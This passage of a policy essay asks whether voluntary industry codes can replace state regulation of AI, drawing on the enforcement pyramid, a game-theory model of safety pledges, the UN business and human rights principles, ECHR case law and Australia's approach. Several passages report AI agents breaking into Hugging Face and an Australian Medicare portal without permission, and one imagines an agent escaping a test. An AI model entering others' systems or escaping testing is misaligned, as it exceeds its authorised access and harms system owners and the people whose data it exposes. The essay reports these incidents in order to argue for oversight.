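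The broadest evidence comes from *Using regulation as a last resort?* (2015), a review of 161 voluntary schemes by the RSPB, a British bird conservation charity. It scored each scheme, as far as the evidence allowed, on whether it met its targets, how ambitious they were and how many companies took part. A scheme must do well on all three. If half of an industry promises to cut emissions by 20%, and only four fifths of those companies do so while nobody else does anything, the industry's emissions fall by only 8%.

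The review found that 82% of the schemes did poorly on at least one measure. Schemes that operated alongside regulation or other policies, or under a credible threat of regulation, did much better. Even among these, only 34% scored at least medium on everything assessed, compared with 8% of the rest.

These figures need some caution because RSPB campaigns for environmental law, found the schemes through web searches, and had enough information to score fewer than a fifth of them on all three measures. It also usually could not establish what would have happened without a scheme. But Andrew King, one of the researchers who studied Responsible Care, reaches a similar conclusion about government pressure. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he writes that effective programmes discipline their members through pressure from campaign groups or the threat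 of regulation.

The oil spill commission describes two cases in which the state relied on self-regulation and it failed. In 2004 the American securities regulator let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The regulator's chairman ended the programme in 2008, during the financial crisis, and called it "fundamentally flawed". American power companies had a voluntary plan for storing toxic coal ash, and the environmental regulator held off making rules. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of the ash.

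### The enforcement pyramid

A threat of law is useful only if the regulator knows when to carry it out. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed an enforcement pyramid. At its base, the regulator persuades and advises. If a company does not cooperate, the regulator moves up to a warning, then a civil fine, then criminal prosecution, and finally suspension or revocation of the company's licence. It moves back down when the company starts to cooperate.

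Most cases should end at the base of the pyramid, which is cheap for everyone and avoids treating an honest mistake as a crime. Companies cooperate at that level because they know the regulator can impose harsher penalties. Ayres and Braithwaite drew a second pyramid for whole industries, with self-regulation at the base and increasingly strict forms of state regulation above it.

Potoski and Prakash's data offer limited support for starting with lenient enforcement. Plants in states whose regulators were slower to fine had better compliance records. But the researchers acknowledge that regulators may be more lenient where companies already behave well.

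The EU's AI Office has something like a full enforcement pyramid for the most advanced models, from informal dialogue through fines to asking for a model's withdrawal. The White House Accord has only the base. A regulator would struggle to use the top level against a model that millions of people depend on. Companies know this, so the middle levels, such as fines, have to be severe enough to hurt them. Gradual escalation also suits catastrophic risks poorly, because the first serious breach may cause the catastrophe.

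### A model of pledges in an AI race

In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) use a mathematical model to argue that pledges can work better than rules that apply to everyone.

Two developers race to build a powerful AI system. In each round, a developer works either safely or unsafely. Safe work costs 1 unit per round, while unsafe work costs nothing and is faster (1.5 times as fast in the paper's main example). The two share 4 units of income per round in proportion to their speed. The first to finish, which takes about 100 rounds at the safe speed, wins 10,000 units, split if they tie. But an unsafe winner may suffer a disaster and lose everything it earned.

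With a 50% chance of disaster, the model's formulas give a developer these average payoffs per round:

| | Rival works safely | Rival works unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Developer works safely | 51 | 0.6 |
| Developer works unsafely | 76 | 38.5 |

Each developer earns more by working unsafely, whatever its rival does. But each would earn more if both worked safely (51) than if neither did (38.5).

How much of a problem this is depends on the chance of disaster. If unsafe work is s times as fast as safe work, the developers' incentives change when that chance passes 1 − 1/s and again when it passes 1 − 1/(3s). For s = 1.5, these boundaries are 33% and 78%. Below 33%, both developers do better if both take the risk. Between 33% and 78%, they face the dilemma in the table. Above 78%, they tend to work safely without outside pressure.

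Han and colleagues then imagine 100 developers who tend to copy whoever is doing well, and compare two policies. Under blanket punishment, any developer that works unsafely loses speed. Under the pledge system, two developers can agree beforehand to work safely. A developer that signs and then cheats loses speed, but one that openly refuses to sign goes unpunished. The punishment comes either from the cheater's rival, which usually loses some speed too, or from an outside institution.

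Pledges do better than blanket punishment in two situations:

1. **The risk is low and punishment is cheap and effective.** Blanket punishment pushes developers into safe work even where the model counts risk-taking as better for everyone. Under pledges, they can decline to sign and go ahead.
2. **The risk is in the middle range and punishing a rival is costly.** Pledges reduce unsafe work more than punishment alone does. Signatories work safely only with other signatories, so a developer gains little by refusing to sign.

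This appeals to governments because, unlike a blanket rule, it wouldn't require them to judge the risk correctly in advance, which is hard with a new technology.

However, a serious limit of the model is that a disaster costs the developer its earnings but harms nobody else. Unsafe development can therefore be the better outcome in the model even when the chance of disaster is 30%. By a rough calculation from the paper's numbers, if the chance of disaster is 20%, harm to outsiders equal to about 70% of the prize from a single disaster would be enough to make safe work better for society.

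The developers in the model also learn which strategy works best by copying one another over many races. Learning this way may work for small failures, but people may not get many attempts at avoiding a catastrophe. The model also assumes that cheating is always detected and that everybody agrees on what "safe" means, while real pledges contain vague words like "robust".

Above all, the pledges in the model are binding. Han and colleagues suggest enforcing them with legal contracts, so their results don't support a pledge without penalties, such as the White House Accord. Deception law is closer to the model, because it also doesn't punish a company that never promised anything.

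### What AI shares with the successes

Frontier AI has some of the features that helped INPO. A small number of companies lead the field, they can easily afford inspectors, and they employ most of the people who understand the technology. One company's accident can also damage the others, which may be why six competitors signed the White House Accord together after the break-ins of 2026. The other conditions are much less favourable:

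| Condition | American nuclear plants | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | Limited by regulation | A race for customers and better models |
| Technology | A few known designs at fixed sites | New models every few months |
| Permission to operate | A federal licence | No general licence in the United States or the EU |
| Who pays for an accident | All operators share the largest losses | Mostly the company responsible, if anyone |
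| Penalty behind the inspections | Closure, or loss of insurance | Fines in the EU; none under the accord |

Competition may be the hardest of these to change. An electricity company gains little from a rival's accident, whereas an AI developer might win the rival's customers. Engineers who inspected a rival developer would also see valuable secrets. The oil spill commission expected oil companies to worry about secrecy too, and about competition law. It also warned against letting a body that lobbies for the industry carry out inspections, and that warning would apply equally to an AI trade association.

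The race also raises the cost of keeping promises. If keeping a promise to delay a launch costs a developer €500 million instead of €50 million, the expected loss of €140 million from the first example is far too small to deter a breach. Outsiders would have to discover more than 71% of breaches, even if each one they discovered drew the full fine. That would take inspectors inside the company and a regulator who acts on what they find, as in the Gujarat audit experiment.

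Shared liability would be easier to copy. If every frontier developer had to pay for part of the damage from any rival's disaster, each would have a strong reason to ask how carefully the others test their models. A developer that considers itself safer than its rivals would be unlikely to volunteer for this. The nuclear industry's liability system didn't rely on companies volunteering, because Congress created it by law.

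## Which duties states can hand over and which they cannot

Congress could make nuclear operators share the cost of accidents because it can bind companies without their consent. Many duties in AI governance don't require that power. For example, somebody has to decide how to measure whether a CV-ranking tool is fair, and the people who know most about that often work for companies, universities and testing firms. Whether self-regulation can replace the state therefore depends on which duty is meant. Supporters of replacement are usually thinking about writing rules, while opponents tend to think about the people who get hurt.

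### The case for leaving it to industry

President Trump is the most powerful supporter of self-regulation. On the day of the White House Accord, he praised AI companies' "tremendous self-policing" and promised never to stifle the technology's growth (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Basu said the accord made self-regulation Washington's response to that year's safety failures. The White House had already set out its approach in March in its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a list of proposals to Congress. Under the framework, Congress would create no new federal body to write AI rules, would rely on existing regulators and "industry-led standards", and would override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens".

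*Industry Self-Regulation*, a 2024 article from BBB National Programs, similarly argues that it is unreasonable to put the federal government in charge of AI policy and that self-regulation has a long-term role as well as a temporary one. BBB National Programs is a non-profit that runs self-regulation schemes for American companies, and it has a stake in this because it was considering whether to become an accountability body for AI.

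The best argument for voluntary codes is that companies can adopt them quickly. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and its duties for hiring tools will start in December 2027, more than six and a half years later. Six competitors signed the White House Accord about two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

Laws can also make bad rules hard to change. California's frontier AI law was only about six months old when the break-in exposed a gap in its reporting rules. OpenAI's policy had gaps too, but the company could announce a rewrite within weeks. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that the freedom to innovate includes finding better ways to make models safe. A statute that prescribed today's monitoring methods could slow that work.

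Companies can apply one code in every country where they operate, whereas most statutes apply only in the country that passed them. This matters most to small firms, because large ones can easily absorb the cost of meeting each country's rules separately. If ten countries each made the CV vendor pay €15,000 for a local audit, it would spend €150,000, compared with perhaps €40,000 for one certificate that buyers everywhere accept.

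The realistic alternative to a code may be no rules. BBB National Programs pointed out in 2024 that Congress had many AI bills but no clear path to passing them, and the impasse continues.

This is a strong case against having legislators write test procedures, but a much weaker one against law in general, because the parts of AI governance that go out of date quickly are mostly technical. For example, a rule that anyone whose software breaks into a computer must tell the owner would have needed no revision between GPT-4 and the models of 2026. Governments can also accept one another's audit results, so that small firms don't have to pay for ten audits.

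Few of these supporters want voluntary measures to replace state regulation entirely. BBB National Programs says it does not want to act "in lieu of government". Even the White House apparently does not want to leave the protection of children to a code of conduct. It would have Congress require AI services that children are likely to use to reduce the risks of sexual exploitation and self-harm, and it would leave states free to enforce their general laws against fraud.

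### What the UN principles ask of states and companies

The most widely accepted account of how these responsibilities divide is the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011), 31 principles that the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in June 2011. They have three parts:

1. **States have a duty to protect.** They must take appropriate steps to "prevent, investigate, punish and redress" human rights abuse by companies.
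2. **Companies have a responsibility to respect.** They should avoid harming people's rights, check for risks and deal with any harm they cause.
3. **Victims need access to remedy.** States must ensure that people whose rights a company has abused can get an effective remedy, through the courts or in other ways.

A government breaches the first duty if it fails to take reasonable steps to prevent discrimination by companies, but a company's discrimination is not in itself a breach by the state. Companies remain responsible for their own conduct even where the government is unable or unwilling to act, and this responsibility "does not diminish" the state's obligations. A vendor's excellent code of conduct therefore gives the government no reason to stop enforcing discrimination law.

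States have considerable freedom in choosing the steps. The official commentary recommends a "smart mix" of national and international, mandatory and voluntary measures. Governments can easily use that phrase to justify using only codes. According to a passage quoted in *Vetting the Discussion Draft* (2024), part of a series on a commentary to the principles, this reading is wrong because principle 1 requires effective legislation and principle 3 requires states to check whether it is still adequate. Elissa Strome, who led Canada's national AI research strategy, similarly told a parliamentary committee that the country's voluntary code was an important first step but "can't be the last step", according to the transcript on openparliament.ca.

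The principles still don't prove that a country needs a special AI law. A government that vigorously enforced its existing discrimination law against biased hiring tools might be doing enough. Zuiderveen Borgesius thought that better enforcement would help but would probably leave a gap, because AI can sort people into new groups that no statute protects. A hiring tool might mark down everyone who applies after midnight. If that group doesn't overlap with any ethnic group, sex or other protected category, most discrimination laws don't apply, even if the result is unfair. Zuiderveen Borgesius favoured separate rules for each sector over one law for all AI. That fits fairly well with the White House's preference for existing regulators.

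The principles are also not binding in themselves and create no new obligations in international law. Their legal force comes from the human rights treaties they are based on, so a state that has signed fewer of those treaties has fewer duties.

### When the state is the customer

Three of the principles apply to the state's own dealings with companies. Under principle 4, states should take extra steps with companies that they own or heavily support. Principle 5 requires adequate oversight of services that a state pays others to provide, because the state keeps its human rights obligations when it privatises a service. Under principle 6, states should promote respect for human rights among the companies they buy from, including through contract terms. If the city rents the CV tool, principle 6 applies. If it pays a company to run its whole recruitment, principle 5 probably applies too, and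 the city has to be able to see what the company is doing.

The UN's working group on business and human rights applied the principles to AI in *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025), drawing on consultations and more than 75 written submissions. It counted over 1,000 AI-related standards and over 50 governance initiatives based on ethics, responsibility or safety, so there is no shortage of voluntary texts. In the working group's view, the question was no longer whether to regulate the purchase and use of AI, but how.

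The report explains why public buyers struggle. Only a few large companies develop AI, which limits the choice and can tie a buyer to one supplier. Officials have little time to question vendors' claims and know less than the vendors about how the systems work. The working group recommends training, public registers of AI systems in use, and notice to people before a system affects them. It also wants companies and public authorities to bear the burden of proof when somebody alleges harm. This change would greatly help the rejected applicant, because the vendor would have to show that its treatment of lateness was fair, instead of her having to prove it unfair without seeing the tool.

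Some of the report's evidence is thin. Many of its examples of good company practice come from submissions or the companies' own websites, and it includes no measurements of whether the practices worked. It recommends copying New York City's compulsory bias audits, although researchers had already found very few published audits there. The trend it describes from voluntary guidelines to binding law looked more convincing in May 2025 than it does now, because the EU has since postponed its duties for hiring tools and Colorado has repealed its duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination.

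### Why delegating a task does not end the duty

European human rights law gives the state's duty more force. The European Court of Human Rights case *Costello-Roberts v. the United Kingdom* (1993) concerned a seven-year-old boy whose headmaster at a private boarding school hit him three times with a gym shoe for offences such as talking in the corridor. The British government argued that it was not directly responsible because it had no role in discipline at private schools.

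The court disagreed for three reasons. The state had to secure children's right to education, and discipline is part of education. Pupils at private schools had the same right as pupils at state schools. And a state "cannot absolve itself from responsibility by delegating its obligations to private bodies or individuals".

The boy still lost, by five votes to four, because the majority did not think the punishment severe enough to count as degrading. The four dissenters on that point, Ryssdal, Thór Vilhjálmsson and colleagues (1993), agreed with the majority that the United Kingdom could be responsible, and wrote that states must keep some control over private schools.

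A second case, *O'Keeffe v. Ireland*, decided by the European Court of Human Rights in 2014, gives a better idea of what that control involves. It concerned a girl whose teacher sexually abused her in 1973. The Irish state paid for most primary schools and set their curriculum, but churches ran them. Official guidance told parents to complain to the school's manager. The manager of the girl's school, a priest, received complaints about the teacher in 1971 and 1973 and passed neither to any state authority. A state inspector visited six times between 1969 and 1973, mainly to check the quality of teaching. No complaint reached a state authority until 1995, after the teacher had retired.

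The court found that Ireland had failed in its duty because it knew that adults committed sexual crimes against children and still handed schools over to private managers without effective state control. The court did not object to private management itself, but Ireland should at least have had ways to detect ill-treatment and report it to a body under state control.

AI governance shares some of these features, though the harms are very different. The White House Accord's auditors report to the company's board, and complaints about a certified company go to a certifier that the company pays. Like the Irish inspector, an auditor who checks a vendor's management records may do that job properly and never come across the harm.

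The comparison is limited because the ban on inhuman treatment is absolute, the victims were young children, and school was compulsory. An adult who applies for a job at a supermarket has a weaker claim to protection. The court has also said that the duty must not place an excessive burden on governments. The duty covers only risks that the authorities knew about or should have known about. This condition is easier to meet for AI agents than it was a year ago, because governments can no longer plausibly claim to be unaware that agents have broken into other people's systems.

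These judgments also don't bind the United States, where most frontier developers are based. In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), the US Supreme Court held that the Constitution's due process clause generally does not oblige the state to protect people from private violence. Americans who think the government should not leave AI safety to companies therefore have to argue mostly on political rather than constitutional grounds.

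### A treaty that lets states choose

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, is the first binding international treaty on AI. It applies in full to public authorities and to private companies acting on their behalf. For other private companies, each state must either apply the treaty's rules or take "other appropriate measures".

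The UN working group says that this leaves a gap in protection because states can decide how far the rules reach private companies, "if at all". That is slightly too harsh, because the treaty still requires every party to address the risks from private companies in a way that fits the treaty's purpose. But a government could argue that a voluntary code is an appropriate measure. Under the treaty, a city that uses the CV tool would have to follow the full rules, while a supermarket that uses it might be covered only by a voluntary code.

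The treaty mostly excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use, but it applies if testing could interfere with human rights. This is more sensible than applying it only after public release, because an agent that escapes from a test and copies patients' records does the same damage as a finished product. The treaty is weaker on the state itself, because it does not cover national defence and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security.

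### Writing, testing and certifying

Private bodies can do most of the technical work. A standards committee is better placed than a parliament to decide how to compare the shortlisting rates of two groups and how many applicants a reliable comparison needs. But whether a tool may shortlist one group at three quarters of the rate of another is more than a technical question, because the answer determines who misses out on jobs, and the people affected have no vote on the committee. If the state hands over this decision completely, the public loses its say over how much harm is acceptable. The state can avoid that by setting the limit itself and keeping the power to reject the committee's text.

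Private testers can also do much of the testing, and some are probably better at testing frontier models than most governments. But a state that left all testing to them would lose the ability to tell good testers from bad ones. It needs enough skilled staff to repeat some of the tests without warning, as the engineering colleges did for pollution readings in Gujarat. The White House framework covers part of this need, since it recommends that Congress ensure national security agencies have the technical capacity to understand frontier models.

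States can also hand over certification, as long as a certificate only informs buyers. TRUSTe's history suggests that someone outside the certification business should be able to punish certifiers that skip their checks. But a state repeats Ireland's mistake if it lets certificates block lawsuits without supervising the certifiers.

### Evidence, outsiders and penalties

Private bodies have a much harder time than states getting evidence from a company that wants to hide it. A contract can give an auditor access to records, but a developer with something serious to hide can refuse and accept the loss of its certificate, a choice it doesn't have under a court order. Papakonstantinou and colleagues contrast AI with aviation, where companies have to report incidents, and note that the United States has no standard compulsory channel for reporting AI failures. Without compulsory reporting, the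 public mostly learns about the accidents that companies are willing to discuss.

Another good reason not to give private bodies the power to compel is that an association run by six developers could use it to search a seventh developer's computers and learn its secrets. Courts can limit what investigators look for and who sees what they find.

It is less clear whether states can hand over the duty of binding companies that refuse to sign. Large customers and insurers can make a standard almost unavoidable, as they did with SOC 2, the data protection audit. If the three biggest cloud companies refused to rent computers to any developer that had not signed a safety code, they might bind more developers than many national laws do. But cloud companies also build AI models or invest in companies that do, so they could use the code to shut out competitors, which is one reason competition law restricts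 such boycotts. A developer with its own data centre could also ignore the cloud companies' refusal. A law would bind that developer too, and voters can remove the lawmakers who passed it.

The harshest private penalties, such as expulsion or a cancelled contract, end the relationship with the company, so the worst offenders get the least supervision. A state can fine a company and keep supervising it. The company can also appeal to a court, which protects firms wrongly accused by their rivals.

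### Compensation and the state's own AI

Private schemes deserve more credit for compensating people than their critics usually give them. Suppose the rejected applicant lost €2,500 in pay, and a lawsuit would cost her €8,000 and take two years. A complaints scheme that paid her €1,500 within a month would be worth more to her than a right to sue that she can't afford to use. The United Nations principles state that such schemes can be faster and cheaper, and can work across borders.

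But the vendor has little reason to offer €1,500 if it knows she could never take it to court. Under the principles, state mechanisms should therefore be the foundation, and a company's complaints scheme must not block access to the courts. A company also can't legitimately be the sole judge of a complaint against it. A voluntary fund might be far too small to cover a catastrophe, and only a law could force developers that never paid into it to contribute.

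Private bodies are least able to take over the task of limiting the state's own use of AI. A developer can refuse to sell to the police but cannot stop them from buying from another company. Anthropic kept its two limits on military use, and the Pentagon switched to other models. Citizens are in a weaker position than customers because they can rarely switch to another provider. The UN working group gives the example of Nigeria's pandemic cash payments, where automatic criteria such as having a mobile phone and a bank account may have excluded people in need.

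Courts can stop a government from using a system, as a Dutch court did in 2020 with System Risk Indication, a tool for detecting benefit fraud. The Netherlands later set up a public register of government algorithms. The White House wants Congress to give Americans a way to seek redress when federal agencies try to censor what people say on AI platforms, so it evidently doesn't think a voluntary promise by those agencies would be enough.

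But governments often exempt themselves. The UN working group points out that law enforcement and migration authorities don't have to list their high-risk systems in the EU's public database, although these are among the uses people most need to know about. So states have strong reasons to neglect the duty that nobody else can perform.

### Australia and the Medicare break-in

In September 2024, the Australian government published a voluntary AI safety standard with ten "guardrails", such as testing systems, keeping records and letting people challenge decisions. It also proposed a similar compulsory list for high-risk uses. In December 2025, it dropped the compulsory list in its National AI Plan and chose instead to rely on existing laws, voluntary guidance and a new AI safety institute.

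In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Nobody told the government until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

Keeping the guardrails would not necessarily have prevented the incident. Parliament might not have passed them by June, and companies would probably have had time to adapt. The guardrails were also mainly meant for companies that build or use AI in high-risk settings, so it is doubtful that they would have stopped an agent from entering a government portal from abroad.

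The delay is better evidence. Australia had technical guidance but no clear duty on the developer to report what its agent had done, and the government would not have learned of the break-in from any certificate. Australian privacy law requires organisations to report serious leaks of personal data they hold, but that duty falls mainly on the owner of the portal, who may not know that anyone broke in. Laws against hacking usually require a person to have intended the access, which is hard to show when an agent acts by itself.

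A short law with little technical detail could close this gap. Parliament could require any company whose AI enters an Australian system without permission to tell the system's owner and a regulator within three days, hand over the AI's logs and pay for the damage. Legislators would not need to understand how the model works, and the rule would not go out of date when the next model came out. Enforcing it against a company in California would be harder, though OpenAI has Australian customers it could lose.

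Supporters of voluntary rules can fairly answer that the damage was small and the government eventually found out. But for about three months, the government could not check this for itself. If the agent had copied patients' records, those patients would not have known during that time.

By November, the government was planning a crackdown on AI, less than a year after it had chosen a voluntary approach. This is an example of the shadow of the state, but the threat of law came only after the accident, so it can't have made anyone more careful beforehand.

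### When the state fails too

One objection is that this compares real companies with an ideal state. Real states often do these jobs badly. New York City weakly enforced its law on hiring tools, and the Pentagon used its buying power against Anthropic's safeguards. The UN working group has received reports that China uses facial recognition to identify dissenters, and that AI has helped identify human rights defenders in India and the Philippines. Giving such governments more power over AI companies could make people less safe.

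This is a serious objection, and the UN principles partly allow for it. Companies have to respect human rights even where the government doesn't, so a developer's refusal to help identify dissenters matters most in those countries. A code with honest audits is also better than waiting for a legislature that won't act, because the state's duty to protect a job applicant doesn't help her if the country has no working regulator.

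But a state's failure does not make private bodies able to do its work. If the courts are too weak to make a developer produce its records, a certifier without any legal power will hardly do better. A company with enough influence to capture a regulator can probably also capture an auditor that it chooses and pays. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that so much faith in self-policing makes it crucial that the leading developers' intentions match the public's interest. Competition among those developers makes that match hard to rely on.

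People also have more ways to correct a failing state, because they can vote, go to court or turn to another level of government. When the federal government chose self-policing, California sued OpenAI anyway, and the EU can fine American developers that sell in the EU. This overlap is untidy and sometimes expensive for companies, but it still protects some people when one government is captured.

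The White House's proposal to override state laws would remove some of that protection. States could still enforce general laws on fraud and consumer protection, so much of California's lawsuit might survive. But states could no longer regulate AI development, which would threaten the California law that makes frontier developers follow their own safety policies. If Congress passed the proposal without adding federal duties, Americans would depend much more on companies keeping their word.
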